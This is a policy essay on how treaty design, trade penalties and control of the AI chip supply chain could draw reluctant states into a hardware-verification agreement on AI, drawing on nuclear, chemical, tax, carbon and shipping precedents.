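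India objected to the clause in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that required India's ratification before the treaty could take effect. It saw the clause as an attempt to pressure it into joining and blocked the text in the negotiating conference, so supporters had to take the treaty to the UN General Assembly. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. The holdouts kept the option of testing, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have used it.

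With so many vetoes, holdouts can also shield one another from pressure. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, so no single holdout could bring the treaty into force by ratifying. The clause puts real pressure on a holdout only when it is the last one. Even if each of the 44 states had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is only about 10%.

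The members already run a worldwide network of stations that can detect nuclear explosions, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea announced a nuclear test. The world benefits from this, but the clause gives holdouts less reason to join when they already enjoy much of what the treaty was meant to provide. Members still lack the important power to demand inspections at a suspected test site, which they can't do until the treaty is in force.

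### Trade limits on chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a low participation threshold with limits on trade with non-members. Members may not send non-members the most dangerous listed chemicals. Since 2000, the ban has also covered a second group of chemicals, which have some industrial uses. Members may export a third group, which industry uses in bulk, only if the buyer's government certifies that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons.

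Hungary became the 65th state to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1996, which meant that the treaty would take effect six months later with or without the United States. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Senators had other reasons too, including the Clinton administration's concessions to sceptics, so we can't tell how many votes were changed by the treaty's limits on trade with non-members. But the limits did give chemical companies a reason to support a treaty that would subject them to inspections.

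The low threshold helped here because the agreement could take effect without the United States. If it had required US ratification to take effect, there would have been no deadline, and American companies would have lost nothing while the Senate delayed.

By 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were outside it. Egypt has long linked joining to Israel's nuclear weapons, which matter far more to it than losing access to some industrial chemicals. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a nerve gas attack near Damascus. International investigators later found that Syrian forces used chemical weapons again after Syria joined.

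Trade limits in a hardware treaty would probably have similarly uneven effects. A government whose companies sell to members might join to protect those sales, but the limits would have less influence on one that wants uncertified computing for its armed forces.

### Nuclear technology as a reward

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a club benefit. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers will pursue disarmament. Almost every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons.

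This benefit was exclusive only while the suppliers withheld it from outsiders, which is hard to do forever when an outsider is a large customer that the suppliers also want as an ally. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. India couldn't accept that condition without giving up its weapons programme. But in 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer ties. India got access to foreign reactors and fuel, kept its weapons, and opened only the facilities it classed as civilian.

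North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors, which the Soviets never delivered. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its weapons programme in exchange for two reactors and fuel oil from an American-led group. That deal broke down, and in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. The treaty allows withdrawal at three months' notice if a state decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

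A state that leaves a treaty can keep running its nuclear reactors, but its AI chips would stop working if they needed a signed update every three months. Certified chips could therefore be a stronger club benefit than reactors, at least until the state learned to make its own. Dependence on updates would also give governments another reason to hesitate before joining.

Payments and promises have persuaded at least one state to join an arms agreement. Ukraine inherited Soviet nuclear warheads in 1991. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1994 in return for reactor fuel, financial help, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke its assurance in 2014 and again in 2022. A state that permanently gives up a strategic advantage needs more than an unenforceable promise.

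### Threats that members did not have to carry out

The Montreal Protocol combined a penalty with payments. It banned trade between members and outsiders in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products containing them. Negotiators also planned to ban products made with the chemicals, but experts judged this impractical. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the trade restrictions, and by July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion to a fund that covered poorer members' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed to create the fund, and eventually every state joined. It is hard to separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the money. The treaty also had unusual advantages, because substitutes were fairly cheap and the companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones. A hardware treaty could restrict trade in uncertified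 chips much as Montreal restricted trade in the chemicals, but a ban on everything designed with uncertified AI would probably be impractical too.

Even the United States has given way to a credible trade threat. In 2002 it imposed tariffs on imported steel, and WTO judges ruled against it. WTO rules then allowed the EU to retaliate, so the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive products such as Florida oranges. A presidential election was a year away, and Florida might again be decisive. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett considers trade agreements easier to enforce than climate agreements because trade takes place between pairs of countries. The EU could retaliate against the United States without hurting anyone else, but a state that stops cutting its emissions in protest harms every country.

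### Collecting the tax that others forgo

In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies with annual revenue above €750 million. The agreement reduces what a tax haven can gain by staying out, and no minimum number of states has to join before it takes effect.

Suppose a company makes €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays €5 million there, €10 million less than the 15% minimum requires. That country has the first right to collect the missing €10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the company has its headquarters can collect it. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can share it. (The actual rules exempt some profit, based on the company's payroll and equipment.) The company pays €15 million in every case, so a low-tax country that stays out saves the company nothing and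 gives up €10 million to other governments.

Ireland, which had a corporate tax rate of 12.5%, was one of nine countries that refused to sign the outline in July 2021. It signed that October, after negotiators changed "at least 15%" to "15%", and later introduced its own top-up tax. Multinationals paid Ireland an additional €1 billion in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July* (2026). In December the government expected the tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, The Irish Times reported in *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

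The United States accepted the minimum tax in concept, as the law firm Fenwick notes, but never passed a law that matched the agreed rules. Other countries could therefore have taxed the low-taxed profits of American companies. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so. That June the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the proposal.

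The details took another six months. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which hosts the negotiations, announced in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) that 147 countries and jurisdictions had approved them. Under this "side-by-side" arrangement, American companies can opt out of the top-up taxes collected by headquarters countries and by third countries. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), the stated reason is that American law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. When the deal was announced, the accounting firm RSM noted that only the United States met the conditions.

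The exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes (Weil, *OECD Inclusive Framework reaches agreement on Pillar Two side by side package*), so Ireland can still collect 15% on American companies' Irish profits. But a country without a top-up tax can again attract American companies with a low rate. In the example, a German company would still pay €15 million, while an American one would pay €5 million plus any additional tax under American law.

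Other governments accepted this partly to avoid a dispute. Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD's Business Group Says* (2026) quotes the OECD's business advisers welcoming a deal that averted possible retaliation. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the result fragmented and flawed but better than abandoning the tax.

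Members of a hardware treaty could likewise waive a border charge on uncertified AI services if the supplier's own government had already collected it, which would give that government a reason to collect the charge itself. But the charge would not make an unchecked program safe, whereas a company has paid its tax in full once another country collects the missing amount.

### Charging for carbon at the border

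The EU's carbon border charge follows the same principle. It applies from January 2026 to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, though importers start paying in 2027. The charge depends on the carbon emitted in production and the price in the EU's carbon market, and it is reduced by any carbon price the producer has paid at home.

Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU price is €80 a tonne. The full charge is €160. If the exporting country has a carbon price of €30, it collects €60 and the EU collects €100. Its government can therefore keep some of the money without making its steel any dearer in Europe. (The charge starts much lower than this because the EU is only gradually withdrawing free permits from its own producers.)

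Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, aluminium and cement. Both had other reasons to do so besides the EU's carbon border charge. India has called the charge unfair, Russia has challenged it at the WTO, and in August 2025 the EU promised the United States more flexibility in applying it. The charge also misses steel that a country uses itself or sells outside the EU, a gap Nordhaus saw in such charges.

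### Shipping, and threats against supporters

The UN's International Maritime Organization (IMO) came close to putting a global price on ships' emissions. Its Net-Zero Framework would limit the greenhouse gases a ship's fuel produces per unit of energy. Ships that exceeded the limit would have to pay into a fund, which would help developing countries clean up their shipping. Registering a ship in a country outside the treaty would do little to help its owner avoid the rules, because members also apply IMO pollution rules to foreign ships in their ports.

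IMO pollution rules usually take effect through tacit acceptance. Once members adopt a rule, it starts on a fixed date at least 16 months later unless enough of them object. Silence counts as consent and opponents have to organise, which is almost the reverse of a normal participation clause. In 2025 several states proposed requiring explicit acceptance instead. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework* (2025) describes the proposed threshold as two-thirds of member governments, with at least half the world's shipping tonnage. The shipowners' association BIMCO warned in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the net zero framework would then start much later, if at all.

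In April 2025, a majority of the countries voting approved the International Maritime Organization's draft framework for a global carbon tax. On 10 October, days before they were due to adopt it, the United States threatened to retaliate against any country that voted for it, including with tariffs, sanctions and visa restrictions, according to Columbia Law School's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year, and its motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China and India voted to adjourn. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had supported the framework in April, abstained. The motion would have failed if nine of the 21 abstainers had voted against it.

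The threats may not explain every change of position. BIMCO notes that many states had already abstained in April, and the framework would have required fuels that are scarce and expensive. Still, such threats can be very effective, and the usual theory of trade penalties doesn't account for an outsider that punishes states for joining. In the ten-state example, a penalty of 0.5 from each member was enough to bring in every remaining state once seven had joined. If one state refuses to join and threatens to punish each state that does, any other state faces penalties from at most eight members. It would lose at most 4 by staying out, and 3.5 plus the threatened punishment by joining. The powerful outsider can therefore keep it out by threatening a punishment only slightly larger than the 0.5 penalty from a single member.

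The year's delay did not produce agreement. E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* reported that the US "will not tolerate" the proposed fund, according to a State Department cable, and that officials were trying to end the measure permanently. The IMO met again in the week ending 4 December 2026. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reported that the EU, China, Brazil and small island states still backed the framework, but that members did not hold the session meant to adopt it.

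They agreed instead on the outline of a weaker text. It replaces two sets of emissions limits with one, which would split into two at an unspecified date. It would also let companies invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. That idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Because companies could earn returns on these investments, they might even profit from exceeding the limits. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reported that negotiators would work on the new text in April 2027 and would not reconsider the old one.

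The head of the IMO, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would find it harder to write the guidelines and certification rules that the measure needs. That concern would apply strongly to proof-checking hardware, where members would have to keep agreeing on standards and updates for years. But avoiding a vote also gives a determined minority great power. Tonga warned that the new text merely postponed the main disputes, and Tuvalu said it might turn to the International Court of Justice.

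### States choose treaties they can keep

High membership does not necessarily mean that a clause worked, because governments tend to join treaties they already expect to keep. Suppose 60 of 100 states would certify their AI hardware without any treaty. If only those 60 sign one, every member will comply and no outsider will, even though the treaty changed no state's behavior.

In an article on the international commons, Barrett calls the record of compliance with international agreements "exemplary" but doesn't take this as proof that enforcement is easy. The 1992 UN climate convention is an extreme case. In 2008 only four states were outside it and compliance was perfect, but it did not require any state to cut emissions.

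Political scientists have tried to separate the effect of a treaty from the reasons for joining it. Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade and found that governments that had accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used a method that allowed for unobserved differences between governments that accepted the rule and those that didn't, and found that the commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year with a comparison of similar countries and still found an effect. The estimated effect of accepting the rule therefore depends on the statistical method, even with decades of data.

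Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) compared more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not seem to deter states. Treaties that offered assistance attracted substantially more members. The last two findings are encouraging for a hardware treaty, which would need a lot of monitoring and could offer members help with chips and proof-writing tools. However, negotiators may include strong enforcement mainly where they already expect states to accept it, in which case the comparison would understate how much enforcement deters states.

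Participation thresholds have the same problem. If negotiators know that about 60 states are willing to join, they can set the threshold at 55 and reach it without changing anyone's mind. A hardware treaty's first members would probably include states with no AI data centres and states whose companies already wanted verifiable chips. Their compliance would be little evidence of how a reluctant chip producer would behave.

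## The AI chip supply chain and the agreements proposed for it

Members of a hardware treaty would have more leverage over a reluctant state if it depended on them for AI chips. Most states depend on a few suppliers, nearly all in the United States or places friendly to it, and several proposed AI treaties offer access to chips as the main incentive to join. Whether that would work depends on which state is holding out and how soon it could get chips elsewhere.

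### Who could refuse to supply an outsider

One to three companies dominate each of the hardest steps in making an AI chip. The table shows the situation in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) and a later post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

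| Step | Main suppliers | What their refusal would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, with the vast majority | Purchases of the leading chips |
| Making the processors | TSMC in Taiwan, with about 90% of the most advanced ones | Production for designers without factories of their own |
| Making extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, with all of them | New factories for the most advanced chips |
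| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Finished AI chips, even for a state that can make processors |

Nuclear technology has a less concentrated supply chain than AI chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

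A state that can't buy finished chips is affected within a few years, as its old ones wear out or fall behind, while one that can't buy lithography machines keeps its existing factories but struggles to build better ones. Scher and colleagues propose controlling the machines more tightly than the chips, because a factory goes on producing for many years. Under their draft agreement, even members would need permission from both the United States and China to buy chipmaking equipment, in case they built up an industry and then left the agreement.

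Members could also sell outsiders only certified chips. Belfield points out that the states where companies make the latest chips could require security features in every chip. If a proof checker were among those features, a state with no chip industry would run proof-checking hardware without joining the agreement. It could host uncertified industry only by using old or smuggled chips, or new ones from a rival supplier.

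### What refusing costs the seller

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion of its $130 billion revenue in China, including Hong Kong. That April the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for stock it could no longer sell, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. But customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply, and its total revenue grew by more than half that year.

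ASML has more at stake, because China accounted for over a third of its sales in 2024. Those sales were only of older kinds of machine, since the Dutch government has never let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet machines there.

The US government soon dropped its refusal. In August 2025 it agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it announced that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25%. A holdout could reasonably expect the members of a hardware treaty to relent as well.

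### How much refusal hurts the buyer

China makes some AI chips itself. Huawei designs chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes without ASML's most advanced machines. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of them that year, when Nvidia was selling millions.

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, which doesn't require importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

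Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

That would be a serious loss for a company whose customers can easily switch. It would matter less to a government, which could give its most important projects priority for domestic chips. The figure is a forecast from people who may have wanted to influence the rule, and it assumes a complete loss of access. It suggests that denial can slow an advanced holdout considerably, but it doesn't show whether any government would accept a hardware mandate to avoid the delay.

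Smuggling makes denying chips to holdouts even less effective. Belfield reported in 2024 that most assessments found relatively little smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, into China. They calculate that 100,000 H100s working together could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most their treaty would allow for training a model, in under three hours. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when it was released in late 2024, took about three times as many operations to train, so the same chips could train a similar model in a working day. A ban can therefore do great commercial damage to a holdout and still leave it with enough chips to be dangerous.

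### Three proposed agreements

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop work towards superintelligence. Members would ban the largest training runs and some AI research. They would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole countries as having adequate AI rules. Each country's own regulator would deal with its companies. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import large numbers of the best chips only if an international agency had found the state compliant with safety rules.

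None of these agreements requires chips to check proofs, but a hardware treaty could use their terms by making a proof-checking mandate the condition for membership or certification.

| | Scher and colleagues | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would start it | The United States and China | A broad group, or a small one that grows | The United States and allied chip suppliers |
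| What outsiders lose | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Sales to members of goods made with AI, and possibly chips | Large purchases of the best chips |
| What members get | Monitored use of AI chips | Access to markets, help with monitoring, safe AI technology | The best chips |
| Minimum number of members | None | None | None |

In a later post, MIRI adds a proposal to ban imports of AI services from non-members, since these could otherwise undercut companies that bear the cost of complying. Members would also share their computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs.

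These benefits are a limited incentive to join, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would let outsiders go on renting monitored chips in member states. A state that only wanted computing power for permitted work could therefore get it without joining. They suggest banning such rentals if necessary. A ban would strengthen the incentive to join, but it might also send customers to unmonitored data centres.

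### When would the agreements start?

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives members 120 days from its entry into force to gather and declare their chips, but none of its 15 articles specifies what brings it into force. In practice it couldn't operate without both leading powers, so the effect is much like a participation clause that names those two states. They are the only initial members of its governing council, which acts by consensus, and inspectors from both would have to approve every training run above a fairly low limit.

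Such a clause would be believable because neither power has much reason to go ahead alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both powers paused but nobody else did, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two powers could therefore start without other countries, but they would have to bring in every other serious developer fairly soon.

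*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes similar rules with a different council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the treaty's members, with one vote each, would fill ten more by election. Most decisions would need only a majority, so the rest of the council could outvote the United States and China even if those two voted together. This draft has no membership threshold either. It might appeal more to smaller states, but the United States and China, the two states it most needs, would have less reason to sign.

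Trager and colleagues suggest working on a broad agreement while a smaller group considers starting its own. Their recommendations set no minimum size for that group. Belfield's proposed agreement would need only a few active members, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in the supply chain.

A participation threshold based on chip production would be awkward because it would depend on Taiwan, which can't ratify most treaties as a state. If TSMC makes 90% of the most advanced processors, a clause requiring ratification by countries that make 80% of them would give Taiwan a veto, and Taiwan might satisfy it alone. China would object if Taiwan tried to ratify. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear commitments as a way around this. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says that it considers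 itself bound by its principles, and it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A hardware treaty could count Taiwan's production under a similar arrangement without requiring Taiwan to ratify.

### Making members enforce the penalties

A member that sells many chips has a reason to leave enforcement to others. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certification, and the remaining members would then have to restrict trade with it too.

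This could work in the earlier example of nine members, where an export ban left the main chip-maker 2.5 worse off. If losing its certificate cost the chip-maker 0.4 in trade with each of the other eight, it would lose 3.2 in total, which is more than 2.5, so it would enforce the ban. But to punish the chip-maker, the other eight would have to stop buying from their main supplier, and they might prefer to overlook the offence, so the rule is more believable against a member that buys chips than against one that makes them.

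The import restrictions would cover goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. In 2023 they might have covered a modest share of trade. As companies use AI to design, market and transport more of what they sell, the restrictions could come to cover nearly all trade. The penalty would then hurt outsiders far more than a charge on AI services would, but it would also hurt members more and be harder to enforce.

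Scher and colleagues' draft also covers advanced chips other than AI chips. Members could sell these to outsiders only with authorisation and tracking. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology as advanced, which includes chips used in ordinary cars and appliances. It also allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort against a state trying to build superintelligence. That threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power would be very dangerous.

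### Leaving

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a member could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It therefore could not build up its capabilities as a member and keep them after leaving, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A state determined to leave might refuse to dismantle anything, so Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they leave out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or members could build chips that stop working unless several governments approve their continued use. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

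The losses a state would face on leaving can also deter it from joining. In the earlier example with penalties of 0.5, the tenth state got 5.5 by joining and 4.5 by staying out. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will have to leave later, and that dismantling its data centres would then reduce its payoff by 20. The expected loss of 2 lowers the value of joining to 3.5, so it stays out.

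### Who signs when nothing binds

Actual agreements require far less. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed it. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

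The Call required little of its members, but that evidently wasn't enough to attract the most important states. They lost nothing by staying out, and the Call gave members no benefit that could be withheld from others. Some leading American companies joined without their government. Their membership could be useful for sharing alerts, but a company can't oblige its competitors to follow the same rules.

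Britain wants to involve more powerful governments. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China are both G20 members, but the group works by consensus, so either could block or weaken the compact.

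The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Certification of the kind Trager and colleagues propose would need the national law first, because the organisation would certify that law.

Most countries would have little for an inspector to check. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the 20 legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments could close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement.

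### A small state with data centres

A small state that rents out computing power but can't make chips would be the easiest holdout to influence. Belfield calls such a state a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and expects other governments to refuse to supply chips to a country that undercuts their rules.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building large data centres, and Belfield expects that they might resent limits on their chip imports. But they have already accepted security and reporting requirements, which the US Commerce Department set in November 2025 when it authorised one company in each country to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. These requirements were much lighter than a hardware mandate, but they show that a buyer will accept some oversight for chips it can't get elsewhere.

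The best penalty for a haven would be to stop selling it new chips and close members' markets to its uncertified services. Neither measure would be enough alone, because a haven that already had plenty of chips could keep serving customers in member states, and one that had lost those customers could still use new chips for its own work.

The best benefit is probably access to computing power. Schwab and colleagues note that many governments without leading AI companies care more about getting a fair share of the gains from AI than about its risks. For a poorer state, using the members' clusters could be worth more than permission to buy chips it can't afford. Trager and colleagues would also have the international organisation monitor companies for any government that lacked the staff to do it.

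### A state that controls part of the supply chain

Chip denial works less well against the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, because each supplies something the other members need. The supplier states also depend on one another. For example, ASML's most advanced machines use a light source that its subsidiary makes in San Diego, which gives the US government some control over exports of the machines.

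In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, after the United States had restricted its own. Belfield attributes their cooperation to shared worries about China and to their alliances with the United States. Those motives would support an agreement among allies but might not support a treaty that China helped to lead.

That treaty, drafted by Scher and colleagues, could also cost suppliers a lot of business. Its council could limit the world's annual production of AI chips, which would directly reduce sales for TSMC and the memory makers. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have no guaranteed seat on the council. However, the draft allows for adding states with particular leverage over AI, and a supplier would have an obvious reason to demand a seat.

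Money could help too, since a supplier's lost sales are fairly easy to estimate. Security may be harder to provide. Many people in Taiwan think the world's dependence on its chips gives other countries a reason to defend it, and Taiwan would not want to weaken that dependence without something reliable in return.

### The United States or China

No likely coalition could deny the United States AI chips for long. American companies design most of them, and TSMC already makes some in Arizona. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could do serious damage by acting together, but they rely on the United States for defence.

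Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up America's lead in AI. The main benefit they offer in return is that China would stop too, which matters most if the American government believes the race is very dangerous. If it does, the models of two powers suggest that monitoring could make an agreement possible and that access to chips would add little.

China already lacks free access to the best chips, so threatening to withhold them would add little pressure. Members could offer to lift the restrictions instead. Belfield argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would be less hostile to China than existing export controls because it would give China a way to qualify for access. In principle, hardware that reported what it ran could make the United States more willing to sell.

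China might not want proof-checking hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor", after American politicians had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied it. A chip that stops working without a foreign signature would increase that fear. China would probably want its own signing key, its own processor design, or both.

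China can also retaliate. It processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced much broader export controls on them, then suspended these for a year under a trade truce in which the United States suspended some of its own new export controls. Members that cut off China's chip supply would therefore have to expect a trade war, in which both sides' restrictions would hurt some of the same companies.

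### How long the leverage lasts

Belfield argues that states can't usefully stockpile AI chips, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. This is convincing if a holdout wants to sell computing services while members' chips keep improving, as they presumably would under a hardware mandate. It is less convincing for the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which would restrict research on better chips, so the holdout's old chips would lose value more slowly.

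Old chips also remain dangerous after they stop being competitive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms divide the computation needed to train a given model by three each year. Suppose an outsider can't buy new chips and a quarter of its remaining chips fail each year. After three years it has 42% of them left, but if the algorithms are 27 times as efficient, those chips can do as much as 11 times what its original stock could have done at the start. The outsider may be far behind the members and still be able to build something it couldn't build when the ban began. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as hardware.

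Certified chips would also take time to develop. Ansari reports estimates of 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms that enforce rules on a chip, and another four years for chips with those mechanisms to become sufficiently widespread. If companies began at the start of 2027, the chips would be widespread enough between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. Scher and colleagues think that members could adapt existing chips sooner, perhaps within one or two years of the technology being ready, provided they already knew where the chips were.

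Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated long enough. Belfield expected no change in the foreseeable future and thought an independent Chinese supply chain was years or even decades away. The members' leverage over China is likely to weaken first, because China is spending heavily on its own industry. Their leverage over a small state would last until China or another supplier had good chips to spare for export.

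### Starting with a few states

If the leverage is temporary, there is a case for using it early. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud services could do a lot before every country had joined, and that each year of delay makes the job harder. Trager and colleagues add that the option of a smaller agreement might help negotiations for a large one, because a state can't demand as much for its signature if the others can go ahead without it.

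The theory of participation clauses suggests a drawback, because a state that knows the others will go ahead can free-ride on them. Denying chips to non-members makes this less attractive. A small state that needs new chips every few years loses access to them by staying out, even if it still benefits from the safety that members provide.

A partial coalition could begin with measures that take little effort. Belfield thinks a useful register of advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies, and states could later add random audits and then security features on the chips themselves. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route for the United States and China. They would first track their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Later they would notify each other of large training runs and test ways of checking them, before agreeing to binding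 limits and seeking more members.

The main objection is that an early coalition without China could speed up China's efforts to do without its members. Belfield admits that chip restrictions encourage smuggling, research into AI that needs less computing power, and domestic chip industries, but he answers that existing export controls already create these incentives. That reply is fair for China, which has faced broad restrictions since 2022, but weaker for other buyers. If a new agreement cut off countries that now buy American chips, Chinese manufacturers would gain customers they might not otherwise have had, and the revenue would help them catch up.

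A coalition that included China would avoid this problem and leave small holdouts with almost nowhere to buy chips. But waiting for China could take years, during which ordinary chips would continue to spread.

Members could reduce the risk by offering outsiders a restricted product instead of none. Belfield suggests chips with limited connections to one another, which buyers couldn't easily combine into a cluster for training the largest models. Once certified chips existed, members could sell those to outsiders too, though this would weaken the penalty for staying out. Some governments would still choose Chinese chips, if those were good enough, to avoid needing a foreign signature for every update.
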